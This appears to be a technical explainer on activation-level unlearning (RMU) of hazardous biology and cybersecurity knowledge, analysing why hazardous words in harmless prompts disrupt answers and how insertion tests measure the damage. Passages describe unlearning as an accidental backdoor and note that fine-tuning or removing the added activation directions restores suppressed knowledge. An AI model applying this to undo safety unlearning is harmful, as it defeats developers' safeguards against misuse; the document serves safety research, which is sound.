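# How activation-level unlearning reacts to hazardous words in harmless prompts, and how to test for the damage

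## What activation-level unlearning does and what it promises to spare

Machine unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest. Interest in it grew out of privacy law, because a model trained on a person's records may still reproduce them after a company deletes the records. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also learn from internet text that includes material on dangerous viruses and on breaking into computers. Developers may want to remove that knowledge before releasing a model to the public. They usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, but refusals can fail, and a model without the knowledge could then reveal little.

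The cleanest method would be to retrain the model from scratch without the offending text, but this is rarely possible for a large language model. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that outsiders often have no access to the training data, and that retraining would be very expensive even if they did. Developers therefore approximate retraining by adjusting the finished model with a short extra round of training.

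Activation-level unlearning is a family of such approximations that work on the numbers inside the model rather than on its output words. The best-known member is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* together with a test for hazardous knowledge.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long vector of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes every token's vector based partly on the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token. Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model from 2023 used in much of the research on RMU, has 32 layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called its activation. Activations depend on context,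 so the word "virus" has different activations in a sentence about influenza and a sentence about laptops.

RMU needs two collections of text, a forget set and a retain set. The forget set contains the knowledge the model should lose, and training scrambles the model's activations on those texts. On the retain set, training keeps the activations as they were.

### The RMU loss

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. Li and colleagues built theirs from two terms:

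$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\left\|M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\right\|_2^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\left\|M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\right\|_2^2\right]
$$

The first term is the forget term. $x_f$ is a text from the forget set, $L_f$ is its length in tokens, and $t$ runs over those tokens. $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the activation of token $t$ at one chosen layer, $\ell$, in the model being trained. $\mathbf{u}$ is a unit vector in a random direction, drawn before training and then kept fixed, and the number $c$ scales it. The double bars give the squared distance between two vectors, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over texts. The term shrinks as the activation of every token in a hazardous text moves toward the same arbitrary point,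 $c\,\mathbf{u}$. Nothing in the formula marks which tokens carry the hazard, so the term treats "the" and "of" the same way as the name of a pathogen.

The second term, the retain term, uses $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$, the activation that the base model (the model before unlearning) computes for the same token at the same layer. The term is zero when the two models' activations are equal on every token of the retain text, and it grows as they diverge. The weight $\alpha$ sets how heavily the retain term counts relative to the first term.

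For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues used layer 7, $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1200$. With that weight, one unit of squared drift on retain text adds as much to the loss as 1,200 units of squared distance from the target on forget text. Training changes only layers 5, 6 and 7, and within those only the feed-forward blocks, where the researchers believed models encode knowledge. The settings for other models were quite different: layer 15, $c = 300$ and $\alpha = 350$ for Yi-34B, and layer 7, $c = 300$ and $\alpha = 1600$ for Mixtral-8x7B. The researchers found these values by search rather than deriving them from theory. The configuration in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025), which follows earlier work, runs for only 150 steps, with a batch size of four and a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$.

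Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that moving activations at layer 7 stops a model from answering because later layers have difficulty processing unusually large activations from early layers. The first version of their method steered activations toward a direction meant to resemble a novice's understanding. They switched to a random direction after further tests showed that the effect came from the size of the activations and that the direction did not matter.

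Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) analyzed how this affects the model's output in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*. They assumed that a well-unlearned model turns each forget token's activation into $c\,\mathbf{u}$ plus a small random error. Under a linear approximation, the raw scores for the next token then follow a normal distribution, whose spread depends on how the remaining layers amplify the error. Because the scores are partly random, the model becomes less confident in any one token and produces a wrong answer or nonsense. A larger $c$ could make the scores more random, but the analysis can't establish this because the later layers are too nonlinear.

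All of this can happen while the knowledge is still in the model. Li and colleagues concede that a method that alters three layers may hide knowledge more than it removes it, and they found that further training on the cybersecurity forget set restored the lost performance.

### The instruments: WMDP and MMLU

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Because publishing truly dangerous facts would itself be dangerous, the questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge. To test how well the proxy works, Li and colleagues kept back 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B was about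 as accurate on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

The questions are separate from the texts used for training. The biology forget set consists of the research papers that the question writers worked from, taken from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. The cybersecurity forget set consists of passages from the code-hosting site GitHub. Li and colleagues searched the site for phrases such as "firmware extraction" and "network sniffing", then had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for offensive technical content and kept those that scored 9 or more. *WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety's online collection of the data, lists about 24,500 entries in the biology set and about 1,000 in the cybersecurity set. For the retain set, Li and colleagues used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They did no unlearning on chemistry because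 they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

RMU never trains on the multiple-choice questions. A model that has unlearned a sample of the literature is meant to fail across the whole field, even on facts posed in a form it did not see during unlearning. The difference in form is large. Thaker and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the WMDP corpora to separate hazardous from harmless text. It did no better than chance on the questions, probably because scraped articles look so unlike exam questions.

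The software shows the model a question with four options, compares the scores the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token, and takes the highest as the answer. Guessing yields 25%, so by convention a WMDP score near 25% counts as successful unlearning. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses 25% as a floor but notes that a model retrained without the hazardous text would probably score higher. Knowledge of ordinary biology is often enough to rule out a wrong option, so a model that unlearning has reduced to chance may have lost some of that knowledge too.

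Researchers mostly use MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to check what unlearning has spared. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) lists 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, which range from mathematics to law. Unlearning should leave a model's score on this test unchanged. Li and colleagues added MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades a model's replies in short conversations.

### The original results

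These are the 2024 figures for the three models Li and colleagues treated, before and after RMU. WMDP and MMLU scores are percentages.

| Model | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

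RMU looks precise on these numbers. Zephyr-7B's scores in both hazardous fields fell most of the way to chance, while its general knowledge score on MMLU fell by only one point. Its chemistry score, which nobody had tried to lower, stayed at 45.8. The three older methods in the comparison did much worse. Selective Synaptic Dampening, the best of them on cybersecurity, left the biology score at 50.2 and still cut MMLU to 40.7.

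The result has held up on the same model, Zephyr-7B, for which *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection* reports RMU scores of 28.8 for biology, 28.0 for cybersecurity and 56.9 for MMLU. It does not carry over unchanged to other models. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) compared twelve unlearning methods, including RMU, by measuring how much each one changed the sensitivity of a model's weights to different bodies of text. RMU barely changed this sensitivity on the much larger Qwen3-32B. On two Llama models, it changed sensitivity to hazardous text more than sensitivity to harmless text from the same field. On Zephyr-7B, it changed sensitivity to the harmless text at least as much as sensitivity to the hazardous text.

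### What counts as a harmless input

Li and colleagues gave examples of what unlearning should remove and what it should spare. A model should lose the ability to help someone synthesise anthrax but keep the ability to explain how to culture yeast. It should still know that ransomware is a type of malware. They also proposed giving everyday users the unlearned model and approved specialists, such as virology researchers, the base model. Any damage to harmless answers would then affect everyday users, who would have no access to the base model.

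Such damage can affect two kinds of question. The first is a question in a neighbouring field, such as a nursing student asking how influenza vaccines work or an office manager asking how to set up a firewall. The second is an unrelated question that happens to contain a forget term, a word or phrase frequent in the forget set. For example, someone might paste in a letter that mentions a positive SARS-CoV-2 test and ask for a politer closing sentence. Some questions fit both descriptions. A survey, *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), gives the example of Botox as a treatment for migraine, which is ordinary medicine but involves a toxin that can be misused as a weapon.

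Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, call this promise retain-robustness. They define it as the capacity of an unlearning method to preserve a model's general knowledge and abilities on retain queries that contain forget terms by accident rather than as an attack. A retain query is a harmless question that the unlearned model should answer as well as the base model does. The definition doesn't make clear whether it covers questions from neighbouring fields, but their description of the model's users includes both people who ask about topics close to the forget set and people whose questions merely include one of its terms. They write that the presence of such a term should have "minimal effects" on performance, but they set no threshold for "minimal".

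Damage from unlearning should therefore be measured against the base model. If Zephyr-7B could not answer a question before unlearning, a wrong answer afterwards is not evidence of harm. Even a real drop is not always damage in neighbouring fields. Thaker and colleagues observe that effective unlearning ought to lower scores on retain questions that draw on the same knowledge as the forget set, so a developer could defend some loss in virology. That defence does not apply when a model fails a geography question because SARS-CoV-2 appears among the wrong answers.

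### Why the usual scores cannot settle it

The results in the table above come from two separate tests, one on hazardous questions and one on general knowledge. Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used this design. Its weakness is that the two sets of questions hardly overlap. A method can do well on both tests by scrambling whatever resembles the forget set and leaving everything else alone, and neither test shows what happens to a question with features of both sets.

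The sorting can be crude. Thaker and colleagues examined a method called ECO, which trains a classifier to recognise hazardous questions and corrupts the model's input when the classifier flags one. The evaluation software opens every prompt with a line naming the subject. The names of harmless subjects generally contained the word "college", which the hazardous names lacked, and the classifier had learned to rely on that word. With the opening line removed, its accuracy fell to 37%, worse than chance.

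Averaging also hides damage in neighbouring fields. If all 57 MMLU subjects counted equally, one of them could fall from 50% to chance and lower the overall score by less than half a point. Li and colleagues recorded steep losses in virology and computer security while Zephyr-7B's overall score dropped by one point. MMLU barely tests the effect of stray forget terms, because few of its questions contain one. An unlearned model could fail every harmless question that mentions SARS-CoV-2 and still keep nearly all of its MMLU score.

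## Why one hazardous word can disrupt a harmless prompt

The term "SARS-CoV-2" in a geography question can disrupt a model's answer, probably because the RMU loss pushes the activations of every token in a forget text toward the same target, $c\,\mathbf{u}$. A paper on a dangerous virus contains hazardous ideas, but also the virus's name, the names of laboratory techniques and the stock phrases of scientific writing. The data don't show whether the push should depend on the hazardous ideas or on the words that accompany them.

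Hazardous words are an easy cue for the model to use. A token's activation can depend only on that token and the ones before it, and the loss weights the opening tokens of a forget text as heavily as the later ones. Training therefore favours a model that starts shifting its activations early, based on little more than the first few words. Because the loss also includes every token after the first hazardous word, the model learns to keep shifting its activations, and no forget text contains a point at which they should return to normal.

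Ordinary words such as "the" and "of" are not disrupted because they appear in both the forget and retain sets, and the heavily weighted retain loss holds their activations in place. A word that appears only in the forget set has no such protection. Wikitext, the usual retain set, dates from 2016, so it cannot contain "SARS-CoV-2", a name virologists introduced in 2020.

RMU's choice of which weights to train may make this worse. A feed-forward block is made up of neurons, each of which fires on certain patterns and then adds something to the activation. RMU's code changes only the weights that set what a neuron adds, not those that set when it fires. A neuron that already fired on virology vocabulary would therefore keep firing on it, and training would turn its output toward $\mathbf{u}$. Early attempts to check this hypothesis directly were inconclusive.

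### An illustration with two weights

A toy model makes the ambiguity concrete. It is only an illustration, and real networks are far more complicated. Let $p$ be 1 if a prompt contains a forget term and 0 if it doesn't. Let $h$ be 1 if the context is hazardous and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model shifts its activations along $\mathbf{u}$ by

$$
\text{shift} = w_p\,p + w_h\,h,
$$

and that training calls for a shift of $s$ on forget texts and zero on retain texts. In the forget set $p$ and $h$ are always 1, and in the retain set they are always 0. The loss is then

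$$
(w_p + w_h - s)^2 + \alpha\,(0)^2 .
$$

The retain term is zero whatever the weights are. The forget term is zero whenever $w_p + w_h = s$, so the loss fixes the sum of the two weights and leaves the split open. These three models all fit the training data perfectly:

| $w_p$ | $w_h$ | Shift on forget text | Shift on retain text | Shift on a harmless prompt with the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
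| $0$ | $s$ | $s$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| $s/2$ | $s/2$ | $s$ | $0$ | $s/2$ |
| $s$ | $0$ | $s$ | $0$ | $s$ |

The first model reacts only to hazardous subject matter, as the developer wants, while the third reacts only to the word. The loss alone does not determine which solution training reaches, but a natural candidate is the one with the smallest weights. Minimising $w_p^2 + w_h^2$ while keeping the sum at $s$ gives $w_p = w_h = s/2$. Ordinary gradient descent from zero reaches the same solution, because the two weights receive identical updates at every step. A harmless prompt that contains the term then gets half the full shift.

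The figure of one half holds only if the two cues are equally strong. If the word's cue were twice as strong, so that $p = 2$ whenever the word appeared, the smallest-weight solution would be $w_p = 2s/5$ and $w_h = s/5$, and the word alone would produce a shift of $4s/5$. A name is probably easier to detect in the early layers that RMU trains than the subject of a whole passage, so the true share could well exceed half.

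It could also be smaller, because no single term appears in every forget text. A hazardous text without the term would require $w_h = s$, which would leave $w_p = 0$. This correction is probably weak, since a virology paper that lacks one forget term usually contains several others. The developer could determine the split more directly by adding a harmless text that contains the term to the retain set.

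### What happens inside an unlearned model

The activations of Zephyr_RMU, the unlearned copy of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues released, look as though the model adds a large vector to them. On a handful of hazardous prompts, the last token's activations depart sharply from the base model's at layer 8, and their norm, or length, jumps there too. The change appears at layer 8 because that layer takes its input from layer 7, which the RMU loss targets.

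The output then turns to gibberish. When asked about drug resistance in influenza, the base model replies in a fluent sentence, while Zephyr_RMU writes "The" followed by blank lines. Zephyr_RMU answers a question about software exploits and a feature of ARM processors with a string of unconnected words. The added vector has one direction for biology and another for cybersecurity. Removing these directions makes the text mostly coherent again and restores some of the lost knowledge.

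In their 2024 analysis, Dang and colleagues found the same pattern on forget texts. When RMU targets an early layer, the activations start shorter than $c$ and lengthen toward it during training. With larger $c$, they also align almost exactly with $\mathbf{u}$. This also affects the output. On 3,260 WMDP questions, the unlearned model's highest next-token score was generally lower than the base model's, which suggests it was less confident.

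These measurements come from hazardous text, so they describe the push but don't show what triggers it. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes RMU as highly sensitive to keywords, with a distortion that lasts through the later tokens. In one hazardous prompt, the distortion began at "vir", the first piece of "virulence". In another example, the model answered a harmless question about protection from bacteria with hand-washing advice that soon turned into nonsense. The bacteria question is the closest of these to an ordinary user's experience, but it is still about microbes, so it can't show whether the model reacted to the word or to the subject.

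### Unlearning as an accidental backdoor

In 2025 Dang and colleagues proposed that unlearning accidentally builds a backdoor into the model. In a backdoor attack, an attacker plants training examples that pair a trigger, such as an odd phrase, with a chosen output. The trained model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

Dang and colleagues rewrite the unlearning loss in the form of such an attack:

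$$
\mathcal{L} = \alpha_f\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(f(T(\mathbf{z}^f)),\,\Omega(\mathbf{z}^f_{\text{ref}})\big)\right] + \alpha_r\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(f(\mathbf{z}^r),\,\mathbf{z}^r_{\text{ref}}\big)\right]
$$

Here $\mathbf{z}^f$ and $\mathbf{z}^r$ are activations on forget and retain texts, and the subscript "ref" marks the base model's version. The function $\ell$ measures the error, and $\alpha_f$ and $\alpha_r$ weight the two parts of the loss. An attacker would use $T$ to insert a trigger, but in unlearning $T$ does nothing because the forget terms are already in the text. $\Omega$ replaces the correct target with the attacker's choice, which in RMU is $c\,\mathbf{u}$. If $\ell$ is squared distance, this is the RMU loss.

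On this account, the forget terms are the triggers and the random vector is the target. When a harmless question contains a forget term, the model produces the target activation and gives a wrong or meaningless answer. Dang and colleagues stress that the model gains no malicious ability. They treat the retain term as a defence against the backdoor, which led them to Random Noise Augmentation (RNA), a method that adds small noise to the retain targets.

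The analogy fits the nearly unchanged MMLU scores, since a backdoored model scores normally on clean inputs. It is less helpful for identifying the trigger. An attacker places one chosen phrase in otherwise ordinary texts, so only that phrase predicts the planted output. In the forget set, the output is predicted by the pathogen's name, the hazardous subject, and even the research-paper style, which differs from the style of the Wikipedia articles in the retain set. Because $T$ does nothing, the equation fits all of these equally well and leaves open the same split as the two-weight example. Evidence that words act as triggers has to come from experiments, such as the one in which Dang and colleagues found that accuracy drops when a forget term replaces a wrong answer option.

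### Theorem 1: from a disturbed activation to a wrong answer

Dang and colleagues also derive how a forget term would change the model's output. Let $\mathbf{z}$ be the unlearned model's activation on a harmless prompt at layer $\ell$, and let $\mathbf{z}^{\text{per}}$ be its activation on the same prompt with a forget term added. The difference is $\boldsymbol{\epsilon} = \mathbf{z}^{\text{per}} - \mathbf{z}$. They assume that $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is small and follows the normal distribution $\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{0}, \eta\mathbf{I})$, which means they treat the term as adding random noise that averages to zero and has the same variance $\eta$ in every direction.

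Theorem 1 states that the resulting change in the output for the next token, $\Delta$, then follows

$$
\Delta \sim \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{0},\, \eta\,\mathbf{J}^\top\mathbf{J}).
$$

$\mathbf{J}$ is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes with each coordinate of $\mathbf{z}$. The derivation takes two lines. For small $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$, a linear approximation of the later layers $f$ gives

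$$
\Delta = f(\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}) - f(\mathbf{z}) \approx \mathbf{J}^\top\boldsymbol{\epsilon}.
$$

A linear function of a normal variable is also normal, with mean and covariance

$$
\mathbf{J}^\top\mathbf{0} = \mathbf{0}, \qquad \mathbf{J}^\top(\eta\mathbf{I})\,\mathbf{J} = \eta\,\mathbf{J}^\top\mathbf{J}.
$$

An invented example shows how this lowers accuracy. Suppose the correct letter scores 2 points higher than its closest rival, and the noise changes this lead by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The rival then scores higher about 2% of the time. If $\eta$ is four times as large, the standard deviation doubles and the rival scores higher about 16% of the time. Accuracy would fall most on questions that were already difficult for the model, where the lead is small.

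Dang and colleagues use the theorem to predict that a larger $c$ means more disruption. The theorem does not contain $c$, so they connect the two by reasoning that a longer target vector makes the activations of forget terms more random, which raises $\eta$.

### The size of the push and the depth of the layer

The prediction concerns $c$, the only part of the target that developers normally tune. Adaptive RMU, a variant used as a baseline in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), replaces the fixed $c$ with $\beta$ times the length of the base model's activation on the same text. Dang and colleagues kept the target at layer 7 and tried a range of values for $c$ and $\beta$. Accuracy on MMLU questions with an inserted forget term tended to fall as either number rose.

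The trend agrees with Theorem 1, but the theorem isn't the only possible explanation. In the two-weight example, the full shift $s$ grows with $c$, so the harmless prompt's share of it grows too, even though the example involves no randomness.

In the 2024 analysis, Dang and colleagues found that a larger $c$ also caused a significant drop in performance on ordinary MMLU questions. Some of the decline on questions with an inserted forget term may therefore be general damage unrelated to the term.

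Another experiment by Dang and colleagues shows how much the two can overlap. They used RMU to make a Llama-2-7B model forget a set of BBC news articles. They then asked it harmless questions, preceded by worked examples from either the forget set or other harmless material. They scored each answer by how closely its wording matched a reference answer.

| | Score after forget-set examples | Score after harmless examples |
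|---|---|---|
| Base model | 51.8 | 64.2 |
| RMU, $c = 100$ | 51.0 | 55.0 |
| RMU, $c = 130$ | 45.4 | 49.0 |
| RMU, $c = 140$ | 38.1 | 36.3 |
| RMU, $c = 150$ | 18.7 | 18.0 |

The scores after forget-set examples and after harmless examples both collapsed as $c$ rose. Dang and colleagues consider these models badly calibrated because they forgot either too little or too much, so the result may not apply to WMDP. It does show that a falling score on prompts with forget material is weak evidence by itself. A developer who tunes $c$ needs to compare that score with the score on clean prompts at the same setting.

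The right value of $c$ also depends on the layer. In 2024 experiments on Zephyr-7B, Dang and colleagues held $c$ at 6.5 and varied the target layer from 3 to 31. RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 and failed from layer 11 on. In the deeper layers, the activations were already longer than 6.5 before training, and training did not change their length. Deeper layers were also less sensitive to added noise. Both findings suggest that unlearning at a deeper layer requires a larger $c$.

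Dang and colleagues conclude that developers should unlearn at earlier layers, where a smaller $c$ is enough, to protect harmless prompts. They infer this from the trend at layer 7 and did not test it by inserting forget terms into prompts for models unlearned at different layers. The inference assumes that a given $c$ is equally disruptive at every layer, but $c = 20$ may disrupt a large-norm activation deep in the network less than $c = 6.5$ disrupts a small-norm activation at layer 7.

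Adaptive RMU scales the push to the length of the activation, and its effect on ordinary questions doesn't rise or fall steadily with layer depth. With $\beta = 5$ on Mistral-7B, another small open model, Dang and colleagues reduced the biology score to near chance at both layer 9 and layer 11. The MMLU score fell from 58.7 to 53.0 at layer 9 and to 35.1 at layer 11. At layer 12, the MMLU score was 54.5 and the biology score was 31.4. Developers should therefore test each layer they consider rather than assume that an earlier one is safer.

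### Is the disturbance really random noise?

Theorem 1 assumes that a forget term adds small noise with no preferred direction. But RMU training moves activations on forget texts a long way toward one fixed point. If a forget term in a harmless prompt triggers even part of that movement, the disturbance should have a clear average direction. This is more obvious because every coordinate of $\mathbf{u}$ starts as a random number between 0 and 1, so the vector has no negative entries to cancel the positive ones.

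The paper's backdoor account also conflicts with the theorem's assumption that the average shift is zero. In that account, a forget term in a harmless question produces the target activation, so the shift is systematically toward $c\,\mathbf{u}$. The account and the theorem can both be right only if the term shifts the activation very weakly toward the target.

It is easy to add a fixed push to the theorem. Let $\boldsymbol{\epsilon} = m\,\mathbf{u} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}'$, where $m$ is the size of the push and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}'$ is the original zero-mean noise. The same two lines then give

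$$
\Delta \sim \mathcal{N}(m\,\mathbf{J}^\top\mathbf{u},\; \eta\,\mathbf{J}^\top\mathbf{J}).
$$

The output now changes by a predictable amount on average, with noise around it. This version is also limited, because the linear approximation holds only for small disturbances. At layer 7 the activations start out shorter than $c$, so half of the full shift would probably be too large for the approximation to hold.

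To support their assumption, Dang and colleagues measured how activations at layer 7 changed when they put a forget term into MMLU questions. They projected the changes onto the first two principal components, the two directions in which the changes varied most. In each unlearned model, the projected points formed a roughly bell-shaped cloud centred near zero.

This is some evidence against a strong on-off reaction. If the term had pushed some tokens far along $\mathbf{u}$ but not others, the tokens would have varied widely in that direction, and the plot would probably have had two clumps or a long tail.

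The centre of the cloud is much less informative. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average from the data before projecting them, which centres the cloud at zero whatever the average was. If Dang and colleagues followed this convention, the plot would not show a constant push shared by all tokens. If the plot also includes tokens that come before the inserted term, they add to the problem by contributing only zeros, because the model processes text from left to right and their activations can't change.

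The plot also covers only two of the 4,096 directions in a Zephyr-7B activation, so it can't show that the noise is equally strong in all of them. It also doesn't show that the changes are small compared with the activations. It includes no base model for comparison, and replacing an answer option with any other phrase would somewhat change the activations of later tokens even without unlearning.

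A developer who has kept $\mathbf{u}$ could check this more directly by measuring how far each change points along $\mathbf{u}$ and averaging the results without subtracting anything first. The developer would then repeat this with the same insertions in the base model. An average near zero in both models would support the noise assumption. A clearly positive average in the unlearned model alone would mean that the word triggers the push along $\mathbf{u}$ that the model learned to apply to the forget set.

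## Testing a model by inserting a hazardous term into ordinary questions

An insertion test adds a hazardous term to a harmless question without changing the correct answer, then checks whether the model still answers correctly. It takes little work to set up because it reuses existing questions. Thaker and colleagues applied it to RMU in 2024, using MMLU questions and the term "SARS-CoV-2", which appears often in the biology forget set. Later studies have compared unlearning methods on MMLU questions altered in this way, usually called perturbed MMLU.

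### The procedure

Thaker and colleagues built and ran their test in four steps:

1. They took the MMLU questions and removed those containing "EXCEPT" or "NOT", because "SARS-CoV-2" could be a correct answer to a question about which item does not belong. This removed 265 questions, 21 of them in college biology.
2. In each remaining question, they picked one wrong option at random and replaced it with "SARS-CoV-2".
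3. They left the correct option and the rest of the question unchanged.
4. They compared the scores of the base model and the unlearned models on the original and altered questions.

Dang and colleagues illustrate the change with an anatomy question about what happens on the same side of the face when a lesion compresses the facial nerve at the stylomastoid foramen, an opening at the base of the skull.

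| Option | Original question | Altered question |
|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | facial paralysis | unchanged |
| B | facial paralysis and loss of taste | unchanged |
| C | facial paralysis, loss of taste and lacrimation | SARS-CoV-19 |
| D | facial paralysis, loss of taste, lacrimation and less saliva | unchanged |

Someone who has never studied anatomy can rule out the new option C and guess among the other three, which raises their chance of being right from a quarter to a third. An undamaged model should therefore do about as well on the altered question as on the original, or a little better.

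Dang and colleagues describe inserting "SARS-CoV-2", but their printed example and appendix have "SARS-CoV-19". No virus has that name, which looks like a blend of SARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19. It is unclear which term they used in the experiment.

### The first results

The base model, Zephyr-7B, generally became more accurate after the swap, but the RMU model became much less accurate. Thaker and colleagues report a "28% drop" across MMLU and a drop of nearly 30% in college biology, and describe the resulting scores as near-random.

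These figures are probably percentage points. RMU's ordinary MMLU score is about 57, so a loss of 28 points would leave about 29, close to the 25 expected from guessing. A loss of 28 per cent would leave about 41, well above chance. In college biology, where RMU normally scores 63.2, the remaining score would be about 33 if the figures are points and about 44 if they are per cent.

The drops in college chemistry and virology were smaller, but this is weak evidence that the model reacts less in those subjects. RMU had already lowered the virology score to about chance, so it could not fall much further. The test can find damage only in subjects where the unlearned model still does well on the original questions. MMLU has only about 100 college chemistry questions, so a difference of several points there could be luck.

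Thaker and colleagues also tested RMU with latent adversarial training (RMU-LAT), which disturbs the model's activations during training to make the unlearning harder to undo. With the term inserted, this model scored below chance in every category they tested, although its developers had reported a score close to the base model's on the unmodified MMLU. A score clearly below chance would mean the model favours wrong answers, perhaps the inserted term itself, but Thaker and colleagues do not report which options it chose.

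### Nine unlearning methods and one term

Dang and colleagues ran the test on nine unlearning methods, all applied to Zephyr-7B. Three of them change activations: RMU, Adaptive RMU and Random Steering Vector (RSV). RSV adds a random vector to a forget token's original activation instead of replacing the activation with a fixed target.

The other six methods act on the model's output probabilities. Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) makes the forget text less probable, and SimNPO is a simpler version. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer refusals such as "I don't know". Dang and colleagues combined each of these three with two ways of limiting changes to the outputs on retain text, which they label KL and MSE after the formulas that measure the change.

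They summarise the damage as a reduction rate, the share of the base model's accuracy that the unlearned model has lost:

$$
\text{reduction rate} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{base}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{unlearned}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{base}}} \times 100\%
$$

On perturbed MMLU, the base model scored 59.8 and the RMU model 47.3. RMU's reduction rate is therefore $(59.8 - 47.3)/59.8$, or 20.9%. The last column below gives the other methods' reduction rates, calculated the same way. The WMDP column gives the average of the biology and cybersecurity scores.

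| Method | WMDP | MMLU | Perturbed MMLU | Reduction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 54.4 | 58.4 | 59.8 | – |
| RSV | 28.4 | 56.6 | 48.8 | 18.4% |
| RMU | 28.2 | 56.8 | 47.3 | 20.9% |
| Adaptive RMU | 28.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 27.6% |
| NPO+MSE | 26.2 | 56.2 | 43.2 | 27.8% |
| DPO+KL | 27.1 | 53.7 | 40.8 | 31.8% |
| SimNPO+KL | 26.8 | 55.9 | 33.3 | 44.3% |
| SimNPO+MSE | 27.1 | 55.9 | 31.2 | 47.8% |
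| NPO+KL | 27.2 | 55.8 | 29.4 | 50.8% |
| DPO+MSE | 25.9 | 53.5 | 24.9 | 58.4% |

All nine methods bring WMDP scores close to chance, and their MMLU scores lie within about three points of one another, so the two standard scores barely distinguish them. When one hazardous term is inserted into the questions, their scores spread over 24 points.

In their text, Dang and colleagues report rates of 19.0% for RMU, 30.2% for Adaptive RMU and 20.8% for RSV, which differ slightly from the rates in their table. The rates for the six output-based methods agree to within a tenth of a percentage point, so the text may use different training runs for the three activation-based methods. RMU and RSV are in the opposite order in the text and the table, so the results do not show which of them reacts less.

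Dang and colleagues conclude that activation-based methods are consistently more robust than output-based methods. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, found nearly the opposite. BLUR is a benchmark of questions that mix forget and retain material, and its insertion test draws each term at random from a list of phrases common in the forget set. In one abstract algebra question, the inserted wrong option is "Mpro", a coronavirus enzyme. Zephyr-7B's accuracy with RMU fell from 61.0 to 49.7. NPO and two other output-based methods, gradient ascent and SCRUB, lost little accuracy and in some cases improved.

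Hu and colleagues also tested output-based methods on models that had unlearned facts about 200 famous people. Replacing a wrong option with one of the famous names changed those models' MMLU scores by less than one point.

They suggest this happens because output-based training makes the model unlikely to output the forget terms, and so less likely to choose an option that contains one. This cannot hold for every model trained this way, because Dang and colleagues used NPO on the same forget sets and base model and saw accuracy collapse. The two teams inserted different terms and trained their models separately, and it is unclear which of these differences matters. A developer therefore has to test the model itself, because knowing the unlearning method is not enough to predict how it will behave.

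### Separating the term from damage that was already there

The reduction rate compares the two models on altered questions only. It therefore also counts damage that affects ordinary questions and has nothing to do with the term. A tester can remove that part by subtracting the gap between the models on the original questions:

$$
\text{extra loss} = (B_{\text{term}} - U_{\text{term}}) - (B_{\text{plain}} - U_{\text{plain}})
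$$

$B$ and $U$ are the accuracies of the base and unlearned models, each measured with and without the term. In Dang and colleagues' table, the RMU model scores 12.5 points below the base model with the term and 1.6 points below without it, so the extra loss is 10.9 points. The 1.6-point correction is small because RMU did little general damage to Zephyr-7B.

It matters much more for Qwen3-8B, a newer model from 2025. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) followed Dang and colleagues' procedure on both models and averaged the results over ten training runs. They also propose a method, but the baseline results alone show the problem.

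| Model and method | Base model, plain → with term | Unlearned model, plain → with term | Reduction rate | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 58.1 → 61.1 | 56.5 → 52.6 | 13.9% | 6.9 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU-LAT | 58.1 → 61.1 | 57.5 → 46.7 | 23.5% | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, RMU | 72.9 → 71.9 | 57.3 → 54.5 | 24.2% | 1.8 |
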